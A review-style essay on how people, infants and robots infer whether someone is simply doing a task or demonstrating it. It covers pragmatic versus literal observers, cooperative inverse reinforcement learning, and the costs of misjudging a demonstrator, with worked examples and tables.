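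People also exaggerate their movements to make them look communicative. In *Communicative intent modulates production and comprehension of actions and gestures*, Trujillo, Simanova and colleagues (2018) recorded 40 people performing 31 actions with objects and miming the same actions. Participants changed the size and timing of their movements when the setting was more communicative.

### What infants make of needless movement

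Babies seem to expect efficient movement well before they can talk. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe a standard test in which a baby watches a figure leap over an obstacle to reach its goal, again and again, until the baby loses interest. The researchers then remove the obstacle, and the figure either leaps as before or goes straight to the goal. Babies tend to look longer at the needless leap, even though they have already seen that movement. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) found a similar reaction in three-month-olds to inefficient reaches that changed an object.

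JST's *Infants like inefficient movements directed towards them* (2021) describes eight experiments with 192 babies in which Masahiro Hirai and two colleagues tested whether needless movement helps babies learn. Four-month-olds watched two side-by-side films of a hand holding out a toy. They preferred a curved movement to a straight one. They also preferred a curved movement with nothing in the way to the same movement around a barrier, but this second preference disappeared when they saw the hands from the side.

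Ten-month-olds watched a hand hold out a toy four times and then saw either that toy or a new one. They looked longer at the new toy, a sign that they remembered the old one, only if the hand had moved towards them in a needless curve. They did not after a straight movement, a curve around a barrier or a curve seen from the side. Each result comes from a separate group of 24 infants, so the difference between them is less certain than it appears.

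The babies may have taken the curve as a sign that someone was showing them the toy, or the curve may just have held their attention. In *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, Bas and Mascaro (2023) say they know of no direct evidence that infants infer from an action's inefficiency that it is meant to communicate.

Their own experiment suggests a different social meaning. Infants of 15 months watched one character take a winding path through a maze and another take an equally winding, and so inefficient, path across an empty space. When a third character had only watched, infants looked longer if it later joined the inefficient character (17.5 seconds) than if it joined the efficient one (10.1 seconds), which suggests that they expected it to prefer the efficient one. When the third character had followed both along their paths, the pattern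 reversed, and infants looked for 21.4 seconds if it joined the efficient character and 14.0 seconds if it joined the inefficient one.

Bas and Mascaro point out that two people may take the same short route because it is the obvious one, but are unlikely to take the same pointless detour by chance, so copying a detour is better evidence of a bond between them. The experiment had only 16 infants in each group and needs repeating, but its result fits the way people use rituals to show that they belong together.

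### What the test misses and what it wrongly picks out

This test can miss signals that are part of a useful action. A leader who raises her wrist on the way to the top of a bottle still grasps the bottle, so the observer has a good practical explanation and no need to look for another. Royka and colleagues acknowledge that their studies treated practical and communicative goals as alternatives, although one action can serve both, as when someone hammers in a nail to show how it is done. They also describe people who use this overlap deliberately, scratching an eye with the middle finger so that they can deny having made the gesture.

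Small changes in movement are hard to read. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, showed 30 adults natural scenes of someone grasping an object to drink from it or to move it, and found only very weak evidence that the viewers could tell the two intentions apart.

An observer using this test can also mistake an odd movement for a message. A man patting each of his pockets may have lost his keys, and someone who tries the same locked door three times may not know that it is locked. Some movements, as in dancing, have no goal beyond themselves. Royka and colleagues cite work by Schachner and Carey in which people who could find neither a practical nor a communicative goal concluded that the actor just wanted to make those movements.

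### Running the test on a machine

A machine would need a much fuller list of practical goals than the one in the grid example. When the actor walks to the unlisted shop, the sum falls to about 0.0002, even lower than for the actor who walked back and forth twice, so the machine would mistake a shopper for someone trying to get its attention. The list would also have to cover searching, checking and making mistakes.

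It would need to know which obstacles are in the way, what the actor believes about them and how a human body moves efficiently. People seem to need this last kind of knowledge too. *Children do not distinguish efficient from inefficient actions during observation* reports that adults could tell efficient from inefficient ways of grasping a hammer, while preschoolers, who have trouble planning such grasps themselves, showed no sign of doing so.

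Finally, the machine needs a realistic estimate of how often people address it. In most of these studies, the instructions said that the person was communicating in about half of the films. Suppose a movement is 50 times as likely from someone who is signalling as from someone who isn't. An observer who starts at even odds would then be 98% sure that the movement is a signal. A household robot that people address with one movement in a hundred would be only 34% sure from the same evidence. If eye contact raised the starting probability to one in five, the robot would be 93% sure.

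## Interpreting an action that is known to be meant for the observer

A pragmatic observer assumes that someone is acting for his benefit, so he can ask why she chose this action and not another.

Ho and colleagues set this reasoning out as a chain:

1. Someone who is doing picks actions that serve her goal.
2. A literal observer works back from those actions to the goal.
3. Someone who is showing picks actions that would lead a literal observer to the right goal, though she still cares about the task.
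4. A pragmatic observer works back from the actions of someone who is showing.

Both observers use Bayes' rule and differ only in the likelihood:

literal observer: probability of the goal ∝ chance of the action if she is doing × prior

pragmatic observer: probability of the goal ∝ chance of the action if she is showing × prior

The probability of the action, if the actor is demonstrating, comes from the formula for choosing a demonstration, which already includes the literal observer's conclusion. The literal observer doesn't have to be present, because he is the learner the pragmatic observer thinks she had in mind.

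### Evidence from what she left out

Suppose a toy has a lever and a knob, and a child knows only that at least one of them does something. The child thinks it equally likely that only the lever works, only the knob works, or both do. An adult pulls the lever and the toy squeaks, so the lever works. If she was just playing, there is still a 50% chance that the knob works too.

Now suppose she is teaching and demonstrates only parts that work. If only the lever works, she has to pull the lever. If both parts work, she can demonstrate the lever, the knob or both, and a literal child would then give the truth a probability of 0.5, 0.5 or 1, respectively. A teacher who chooses in proportion to these probabilities demonstrates the lever alone a quarter of the time. A pragmatic child who sees only the lever demonstrated therefore weighs 1 against 0.25 and puts the chance that the knob works at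 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2.

The chain can continue, since the teacher might plan for a pragmatic child, who might allow for that.

| What the child assumes about the adult | Probability that the knob works too |
|---|---|
| She is playing | 0.50 |
| She is teaching a literal child | 0.20 |
| She is teaching a pragmatic child | 0.13 |
| She is teaching a child who allows for that as well | 0.09 |

The first pragmatic step adds the most and each later one adds less, which is one reason a literal and a pragmatic level usually suffice. Ho and colleagues also cite research on games, in which models of this kind predict behaviour well after a few levels. Adding more levels can even make the observer's inferences worse. With infinitely many levels, the child becomes certain that the knob does nothing, even though the adult may have forgotten about it or run out of time.

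### Children who think the lesson is complete

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues make the same argument for a toy with any number of parts. They tested it on 85 children aged four to six, using a toy that squeaked when someone pulled a tube. The toy also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror inside a tube. For one group, an adult said she would show how her toy worked, then pulled the tube. For a second group she did the same, but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. For a third she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. She then told all the children to see if they could work out how the toy worked, and left them to play.

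| What the adult did | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of play on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeaker | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then broke off | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Found it by accident | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Demonstrated nothing | 206 | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

The children who had the full lesson explored less and found fewer of the other functions. The second group is the most useful comparison because those children heard the same words and saw the same demonstration, so the adult's way of addressing them cannot explain the difference. In their case, though, she might have gone on to demonstrate more. The statistical tests compared the taught group with the other three combined, and the taught children played for only 13 seconds less than those who saw the accident. But the taught children tried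 fewer kinds of action even within the first minute.

In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching her teach an adult. This fits the theory, because teachers choose what to demonstrate based on what the learner already knows. A child can assume that another child knows about as much as she does, but an adult might already have known about the light.

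*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* reports a later study in which teaching narrowed children's exploration of a four-function toy only when the adult also demonstrated a function. The pragmatic account would predict this, because an adult who gives instructions without demonstrating anything has not chosen one function over the others, so children can infer little from the functions she leaves out.

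### Copying steps that seem unnecessary

The same reasoning applies to steps that a teacher includes in a demonstration. In *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) had an adult try five sequences of three actions on a toy. The three sequences that made it play music all ended with the same two actions, and the other two did not contain that pair. The first action therefore looked unnecessary, although no child had seen the pair performed alone.

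When the adult told 27 preschoolers that she did not know how the toy worked, ten copied a full three-step sequence that had worked and seven performed only the two-step version. When she told another 27 that she would show them how it worked, fourteen copied a full sequence and none performed only the two-step version. The rest of each group tried something else. Full copying did not rise by much, so the difference between the groups is mainly that no child in the second group used the short version. A child who trusts the teacher has a good reason to avoid it, since someone who knew that two steps were enough could have demonstrated only two.

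Psychologists call the copying of needless steps overimitation, and teaching is not its only cause. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* describes a study in which five-year-olds copied unnecessary actions whether or not the adult was communicating with them. The adult's wording can also matter. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* describes a study by Clegg and Legare in which children copied inefficient actions more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after hearing that one particular person always did it this way.

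Ho and colleagues applied their model to earlier studies of this kind. In one, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, an adult again switched on a light with her head, while her hands were either free or holding a blanket around her. Infants copied the head movement more often when her hands had been free, but only if she had addressed them first. When her hands were full, she had not chosen to use her head instead of her hands, so a pragmatic observer had no such choice to interpret.

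In another experiment, by Butler and Markman, an adult who was tidying up put a wooden block down on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds who were then given similar but non-magnetic blocks tried harder to pick up paperclips with them if the adult had said "Look, watch this" than if she had put the block there without comment or seemed to drop it. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. To a literal observer, putting the block on the paperclips is an odd way to tidy up and probably a slip. A pragmatic observer can explain it by the adult's wish to teach, which also makes the evidence about magnetism stronger.

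In both studies, children spent their effort on what the adult had demonstrated, even though the lesson made them explore more here and less with the squeaking toy. Ho and colleagues built these models after the results were known, so the match is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

### How much adults gain

In experiment 1b, Ho and colleagues showed new adult participants paths from the coloured-tile task and asked them to judge which colours were safe. Half of the 464 paths came from players who were doing the task and half from players who were showing it. Some participants learned beforehand that the player was trying to communicate, while the others heard nothing about it.

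Receiving a path that a player had made to teach raised the odds of a correct judgement about 1.5 times, and being told that the player meant to teach raised them about 1.14 times. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 78% of the time with the teaching path, or 73% with the instruction. The effect of the instruction only just reached significance, and it was absent in the green-tile task. The instruction raised people's confidence about as much as a better demonstration did, although it improved their accuracy less.

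The effect may be small because the people who heard nothing could still have guessed that some players were teaching. A literal observer also gets most of the benefit of a good demonstration. Ho and colleagues gave the recorded green-tile paths to computer models of a literal and a pragmatic observer. Replacing a doing path with a showing path raised the probability of the right answer by about 8 percentage points for the literal model and 11 for the pragmatic one.

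People infer more from what someone didn't do when the alternatives are clear. In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (2025), Bohn and Frank used an online game in which a cartoon animal stood between two tables, one with a single toy and the other with the same toy and a different one. The animal turned to the table with two toys, and participants had to give it the toy it wanted. If it had wanted the toy that was on both tables, it could have turned to the table that held only that toy. Participants chose the toy that was only on the two-toy table about 80% of the time, even when the animal neither pointed nor spoke.

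Bohn and Frank then removed the animal's choice in various ways. When a barrier hid the single toy from the animal, participants chose the other toy 51% of the time, which is about chance. When the single toy appeared only after the animal had asked, they chose the other toy 45% of the time, compared with 67% in the ordinary version of that experiment. When a tornado spun the animal round and dropped it facing the table with two toys, the figure was 53%, compared with 80% when the animal turned by itself. The results were less clear when the animal turned because a bell rang or someone greeted it, perhaps because it still chose to turn. The samples were small and made up of adults tested online, but the results suggest that people draw conclusions from an omission only if the actor knew of the alternative and was free to choose it.

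### A game in which only the person knows the reward

In the studies so far, one person acts and another learns. A household robot would do both, since it learns what someone wants while helping her get it. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns it into a game played by a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Each sees what the other does.

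Because the reward is shared, the robot should want the person to get what she wants. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. The shared reward also gives each player a reason to communicate. The person gains by teaching, because a better-informed robot is more useful to her, and the robot gains by learning or asking. The rules do not need separate rewards for teaching, learning or asking.

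Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting efficiently is not always the best way to teach such a robot. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49.

| What she makes | Worth of her items | What the robot then makes | Worth of its items | Total |
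|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would learn that she prefers staples but not that her preference is slight, and would make too many. By making one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains about 4 on the robot's. This is her best choice whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do it only if she valued the two exactly equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach this way, even if the robot's software assumes they will not.

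They also simulated a person who demonstrated a path on a grid, after which the robot acted alone. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better when the person chose a path to teach it than when they chose a path for its own reward. Paths chosen for their own reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, while paths chosen to teach visited every good area. The robot learned most when it expected moderate noise in the person's behaviour. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the path, and if it expected perfect behaviour, it could not distinguish between reward functions with the same best path.

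*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a related problem in which the person and the learner act at the same time instead of taking turns.

### A robot that expects her to teach

In the paperclip example, the robot can take the person's choice literally and still make the right items. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, looked for a solution to the game in which the robot allows for her teaching. Their person is noisily rational about the result the two of them can expect together:

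chance of an action ∝ e^(β × value the pair can expect after it)

That value depends on what the robot will believe after seeing the action, because its beliefs determine how well it helps. Those beliefs depend in turn on how the robot expects her to act. Fisac and colleagues therefore solve for her way of acting and the robot's way of interpreting it together, so that each fits the other, rather than stopping after two levels. Unlike the father tying his daughter's shoes, this person has no separate wish to teach and does so only as far as it helps get the job done.

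One test of the idea used a simulated kitchen. In one example, the person wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot thinks she wants salad, which does. On her second turn she waits. A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew which dish she wanted, so her waiting could mean that she wants salad and is leaving the spinach to the robot. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added the spinach to make this clear, so it concludes that she wants soup. She acts the same way with both robots, but only the pragmatic one helps her finish the meal.

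The table shows how often the pair cooked the right meal when there were four recipes.

| Person's choices | Person ignores what the robot infers, literal robot | Person takes it into account, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Fairly noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Slightly noisy (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Always the best | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large unless the person acts almost at random. But both the person and the robot differ between the two columns, so the table does not show how much the robot's interpretation contributes by itself. The people were also simulated and behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot's model predicted, so the test shows that the solution works if that model is right, but does not check whether real people behave that way.

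The model also requires the person to know roughly what the robot believes at each moment. Real teachers often misjudge this, as the adults who taught a program to sort cards seem to have done. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues) acknowledges a similar limit in an early version of its model, where the teacher always knows how the learner's beliefs will change.

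An artificial learner need not assume that an actor is showing. Ho and colleagues also built a model observer that starts out uncertain and infers from the path both what the player knows and whether she is trying to communicate it. Given real players' paths, it assigned communication a higher probability when the players had in fact been showing, by about 9 percentage points for the coloured tiles and 17 for the green ones. These differences are modest, but the model used only the path, without cues such as eye contact or a greeting.

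### Why both sides need the same convention

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe good communication between a teacher and a learner as a fixed point, meaning a pair of rules that no longer changes when each side adjusts to the other. There can be more than one such pair. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. The system works if both take the blue button to mean the blue object, and it works equally well if both take it to mean the red object. But if each follows a different rule, the robot brings the wrong object every time, even though neither has made a reasoning mistake.

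People often solve such problems by choosing the option that stands out, here the matching colours. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the problem open. Their method for finding the best pair of strategies assumes the person and the robot can agree on them before the game starts, an assumption they admit is unrealistic.

Demonstrations are easier to agree on than button presses because they mean something before anyone adopts a convention. Even a literal observer can take walking on the grass as evidence that the grass is allowed. A pragmatic observer who starts from that interpretation will strengthen the conclusion and has no reason to reverse it. Pressing a coloured button has no such practical meaning. This is an argument for building the chain of reasoning up from someone who is simply doing the task, as Ho and colleagues do, instead of searching for any pair of demonstrator and observer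 rules that fit each other. It also means that the demonstrator and observer must have similar ideas of which actions are efficient, or they will start from different literal meanings.

In *Intuitive Signaling Through an "Imagined We"*, Stacy, Zhao and colleagues start from shared agency, the idea that people who cooperate can think and plan as a group. They treat a signal as a rational action, which the partners choose and interpret in light of what would be best for them both. The partners can then rely heavily on context to interpret an ambiguous signal, because many of its possible meanings would not help the pair. In simulations of a new task, their model did better than several simpler ones.

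## What happens when the observer's assumption about the actor is wrong

A pragmatic observer learns more than a literal one from a teacher who leaves something out, but he can also see a lesson in the behaviour of someone who is just going about her day. Engineers use the term misspecification for a mismatch between the observer's model of the actor and her actual behaviour. As the park example showed, an observer can mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching, or teaching for ordinary behaviour. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse, and proved an answer that holds for a very general class of tasks.

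### The ranking and its proof

Their proof covers any game in which the person and the observer receive the same payoff, like the cooperative game in the previous section. The payoff can be the reward that a robot later earns for her, or just the accuracy of its conclusion. Write U(person, observer) for the payoff that a pair can expect. The proof needs three assumptions:

- No observer does better with a doing person than the literal observer.
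- A showing person does at least as well with the literal observer as a doing person would.
- No observer does better with a showing person than the pragmatic observer.

The ranking is then:

U(showing, pragmatic) ≥ U(showing, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, pragmatic)

Each inequality takes one line to prove:

1. U(showing, pragmatic) ≥ U(showing, literal), by the third assumption.
2. U(showing, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal), by the second.
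3. U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, pragmatic), by the first.

Lines 2 and 3 together imply that interpreting a showing person literally is never worse than interpreting a doing person pragmatically. The second assumption is weak because it requires only that the showing person teach no worse than if she had ignored the observer.

The ranking doesn't determine which observer an engineer should build, because it compares pairs in which both the person and the observer differ, and the engineer chooses only the observer. A showing person also gives better evidence to a literal observer, which partly explains why a showing person and a pragmatic observer do well together. The engineer needs to know how much a pragmatic observer gains when people are showing (line 1) and how much it loses when they are doing (line 3). The proof doesn't show which is larger.

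### Scoring the walk past the grass

In the park example, the observer again starts at even odds on whether the grass is forbidden. When it is allowed, a doing person still takes the pavement half the time, while a showing person never does. Both the literal and the pragmatic observer conclude from a walk on the grass that it is allowed. After a walk on the pavement, the literal observer gives "forbidden" a probability of two thirds, and the pragmatic observer is certain of it.

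We can score each pairing by the squared shortfall, (1 − p)², where p is the probability the observer gives to the truth. A perfect score is zero.

| Pairing | Grass allowed | Grass forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing, pragmatic observer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Showing, literal observer | 0 | (1/3)² = 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Doing, literal observer | ½ × (2/3)² = 0.222 | (1/3)² = 0.111 | 0.167 |
| Doing, pragmatic observer | ½ × 1² = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

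All of the pragmatic observer's loss comes from cases where a doing person happens to take the pavement beside a lawn she could have crossed. He is then certain that the lawn is forbidden, and the squared score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If he only had to name the likelier answer, he would do as well as the literal observer, because both would say "forbidden". So in the park, the choice between them matters only to an observer who acts on how sure he is, for instance when deciding whether to ask.

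The pragmatic observer's average score per walk is 0.056 lower (better) than the literal observer's if the person is showing, and 0.083 higher (worse) if she is doing. If q is the share of people who are showing, the pragmatic observer's average score is 0.25 × (1 − q), and the literal observer's is 0.167 − 0.111 × q. The two are equal when q is 0.6, so the pragmatic interpretation is better here only if more than 60% of people are showing.

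An observer can also weigh both possibilities. He reasons that if walking on the grass were allowed, a walker picked at random would take the pavement with probability (1 − q)/2, and he uses this to infer whether it is allowed. The table shows how well he does if he knows q.

| Share of people showing | Literal observer | Pragmatic observer | Observer who weighs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
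| 30% | 0.133 | 0.175 | 0.130 |
| 60% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| 90% | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| 100% | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

He never does worse than either of the others, and he doesn't need to know q very well. If he assumes that half of people are showing, he gives "forbidden" a probability of 0.8 after a walk on the pavement, and scores 0.18 with people who are doing and 0.02 with people who are showing. That beats both fixed observers as long as the true share of people showing is between about 27% and 78%.

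### The test on people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then compared the pairings on demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing*, in which 60 people had crossed the coloured tiles. Some were just doing the task, and others were showing it to a learner. Each observer picked the most probable of the eight reward functions, and the researchers counted how often it was right. The pragmatic observer assumed that people teach as in the model where the teacher values a rise in the learner's belief, with the settings that had best matched people in earlier work.

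As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic observer did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal observer did with people who were trying to teach. But the literal observer also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach. That difference wasn't significant, so the safe conclusion is that the pragmatic observer had no advantage with the people it was designed for. It did do better than the literal observer with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem must lie in how real teachers differ from simulated ones.

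Some people who were asked to teach may have just done the task. The doing model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the showing model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people who were asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group of teachers in which only 70% followed the showing model, the pragmatic observer's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal observer's accuracy hardly changed.

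They also tried a model that blends the two within each person:

chance of an action = α × chance if she is showing + (1 − α) × chance if she is doing

An α of 0.5 best fit the teaching group as a whole, but the best values for individuals tended towards one end of the range or the other. The pragmatic observer was less accurate when simulated people varied in this way. It was right 90% of the time when each had the α fitted to a real person, and 97% of the time when all had an α of 0.5.

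This explains only part of the result. In simulation, the pragmatic observer did better than the literal one even at 90%, but with real people it did not. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in other ways, which they could not identify, and that the literal observer is more robust to these too. They consider this the main reason to prefer the literal observer.

### Better predictions without better inferences

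Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic observer the blended model did not improve its inferences, even though that model predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model.

They use a small example to explain how this can happen. It has two possible goals, A and B, and three possible actions. Of nine people, three want A, of whom two take action 1 and one takes action 2. The other six want B, of whom two take action 2 and four take action 3. Two models agree about people who want A but disagree about people who want B.

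| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A (both models) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Wants B, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Wants B, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches what people did exactly, and gives the nine observed actions four times the probability that the second does. But actions 1 and 3 reveal the goal under either model, so for inference only action 2 matters. An observer who starts at even odds and uses the first model stays at even odds after action 2. With the second model he gives B two thirds, which is closer to the mark, since two of the three people who took action 2 wanted B. The probability he gives to all nine true goals is (1/2)³, or 0.125, with the first model and (1/3) × (2/3)², or 0.148, with the second. (The paper prints the last power as a cube, which would reverse the result, but the claim itself is correct.)

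The example depends on a second mistake, which is that the observer starts at even odds although twice as many people want B. The second model's error happens to make up for this. If he used the accurate model and also started from the right odds, he would reach two thirds as well. A more accurate model of people's behaviour may therefore not give better inferences if another part of the calculation is wrong. Its extra accuracy may also come from predicting habits that have nothing to do with which colours are safe. Milli and Dragan suggest choosing the model that gives the best inferences instead of the one that best predicts behaviour, but this makes the fitting much harder.

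### How far the result reaches

The theorem is general, but the finding that a literal observer does at least as well with real teachers comes from one task, with eight possible reward functions and one model of showing. A better model of how people teach might reverse that result. The players were also teaching another person and never saw what a robot concluded from their paths, so they could not adapt to it.

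People adapt when they can. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), users laid out pieces to convey a pattern to a literal robot and to a pragmatic one. They reported having to place more pieces to convey the pattern's size to the literal robot, while the pragmatic robot could infer it from the corners. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots might be better if people find them easier to teach. These users' comments suggest that the pragmatic robot was easier to teach, at least in a task where people can try both.

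The actor can also be wrong about the observer. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) simulates a game in which a speaker describes one of several pictures in one or two words. A speaker who expects a pragmatic listener leaves more out than one who expects a literal listener.

| | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
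| Plain speaker | 85.5% correct | 85.6% correct |
| Terse speaker | 80.5% correct | 81.2% correct |

The listener's assumption had little effect on accuracy here compared with the speaker's. The listener had learned the words imperfectly, so the plain speaker's extra words helped whichever way it reasoned. Accuracy also doesn't count the effort that the terse speaker saves. When the listeners had to learn the words from these speakers, the pragmatic learner reached 84.8% after lessons from the plain speaker and 83.2% after lessons from the terse one, compared with 80.7% and 79.1% for the literal learner. This is the opposite of the result with the tiles, but the simulated speakers chose their words by the kind of reasoning the pragmatic learner expects, and the people crossing the tiles apparently didn't reason that way.

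Some newer work on wrong models of people concerns other mistakes. *MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns a reward function from several kinds of feedback at once, includes tests in which the learner assumes people are nearly rational when their feedback is very noisy, or misjudges how readily they stop the system. None of these tests varies whether the person is teaching. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which someone evaluating code misses a security flaw. The system can still recover what she wants if its model of her includes what she believed about the code.

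### A literal robot that ignores correction

Lazarski and Fisac (2026) give the most direct reply to Milli and Dragan in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds better to what people do, even when its model of them is inaccurate.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. After one turn each, two blocks stand one on top of the other. The wide shape, as we can call it, needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Someone working alone on the wide shape would have to place the next block at the side, while someone working on the tall shape could equally well do either. If the robot gave the wide shape a probability of b beforehand, a literal robot that sees her place a block at the side arrives at:

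probability of the wide shape = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, this comes to one third. The robot still thinks the tall shape is likelier, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes the tall shape. Whenever b is below one third, no move gets her the wide shape. Having the robot assume that she never makes mistakes doesn't help, because her best move for the wide shape is also a good move for the tall one.

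A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top, since a block there can't suggest the wide shape. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, whatever it believed beforehand. She loses nothing by signalling, because both moves were equally good for the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in games like this, where every goal has its own signal and people can signal without any loss, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result. The proof assumes that people choose almost perfectly. Their tests compared the two robots' beliefs in the block example and involved no real people.

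The pragmatic robot is more responsive, but responding to everything doesn't always help. The table shows how often the pair would finish the right shape if one person in five wanted the wide shape and the robot knew that proportion.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person is showing | 80% | 100% |
| Person is doing | 80% | 60% |

The pragmatic robot fails when someone who is doing rather than showing wants the tall shape and starts at the side, a case the literal robot handles well. So the pragmatic robot is better on average only if more than half of people are showing. If 30% of people want the wide shape, that threshold falls to about 14%, so the 60% from the park is specific to the park.

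Averages also don't show whom the failures affect. The literal robot fails only people who want the less common shape, and they can do nothing about it. Someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can start on top next time. That seems a strong advantage if people use the robot repeatedly, though it depends on their working out how the robot interpreted their first move.

### Estimating whether someone is teaching

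The observer who weighs both possibilities in the park still treats every walker alike. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, have the robot learn how each person teaches while it learns what she wants. It keeps a probability for every combination of goal and teaching strategy:

new probability of goal and strategy ∝ chance of the action, given both × old probability of goal and strategy

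Suppose that after the walker passes each lawn in the park, the observer learns from a sign at the far end whether the grass was allowed. He starts with a probability of one half that she is showing. If she walked on grass that was allowed, the probability rises to two thirds, and after a second such lawn to 0.8. If she kept to the pavement beside a lawn she was allowed to cross, he knows that she isn't showing and can interpret her literally from then on. Lawns where the grass was forbidden don't change his estimate, because everyone takes the pavement there.

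In Losey and O'Malley's main example, a person points to one short screw, and the robot then has to sort ten screws into short and long. Some people point to a screw near the cutoff, which is the most helpful choice, and others point to any short screw. In simulations of 100,000 users, the robot that learned each user's strategy sorted more screws correctly than robots that assumed one strategy for everybody. Even when 90% of users pointed near the cutoff and the robot started out treating the two strategies as equally likely, it ended up sorting as well as a robot that had been told each user's strategy. A robot that kept treating the two strategies as equally likely did worse than one that assumed everyone pointed near the cutoff.

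In a second simulation, users demonstrated routes on a grid and leaned to different degrees towards or away from squares with high rewards. The robot that estimated this leaning again did better than robots with a fixed assumption, even when some of the users' moves were random. However, the fixed robots all assumed the strongest possible leaning one way or the other. Losey and O'Malley did not include a robot that assumed no leaning, which is the usual noisily rational model, so we can't tell from the simulation how much their method gains over an ordinary literal observer. They also assume that a person's strategy stays the same whatever the robot does.

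In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) describe a learner that infers the teacher's goal from the goal it would have had itself if it had moved the same way. It also practises moving in ways that would let it tell its own goals apart. In block-stacking simulations, learning was faster when this learner was paired with a teacher trained to avoid ambiguous demonstrations, particularly when there were few demonstrations. They call the learner pragmatic, but it doesn't work out why the teacher chose one demonstration over another, so Milli and Dragan's ranking does not apply to it.

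### People and language models that adjust to a partner

People make estimates of this kind in conversation. Someone who hears "pick up the tall cup" normally infers that there is also a short one. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes experiments in which listeners stopped drawing this inference when the speaker used adjectives carelessly, even though nobody had told them she would.

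Observers can also discard too much of their reasoning about the actor. In *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, Mayn, Duff and colleagues told people that a simple computer program was choosing at random among the true descriptions of an object. In a typical round, the program sent "green", and there was a green square and a green triangle. It had no word for "square", so it would always describe the square as green, but it would call the triangle green only half the time. This made the square twice as likely as the triangle. Most of the 79 people in the analysis gave the two objects equal chances, and only one worked out the right odds in the first half of the experiment. Practice in listing every true message for each object didn't help.

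The literal observer in the park makes the same calculation when he assigns "forbidden" a probability of two thirds after seeing the actor walk on the pavement. So once people believe that a partner isn't trying to communicate, they may ignore evidence that even a literal observer would use.

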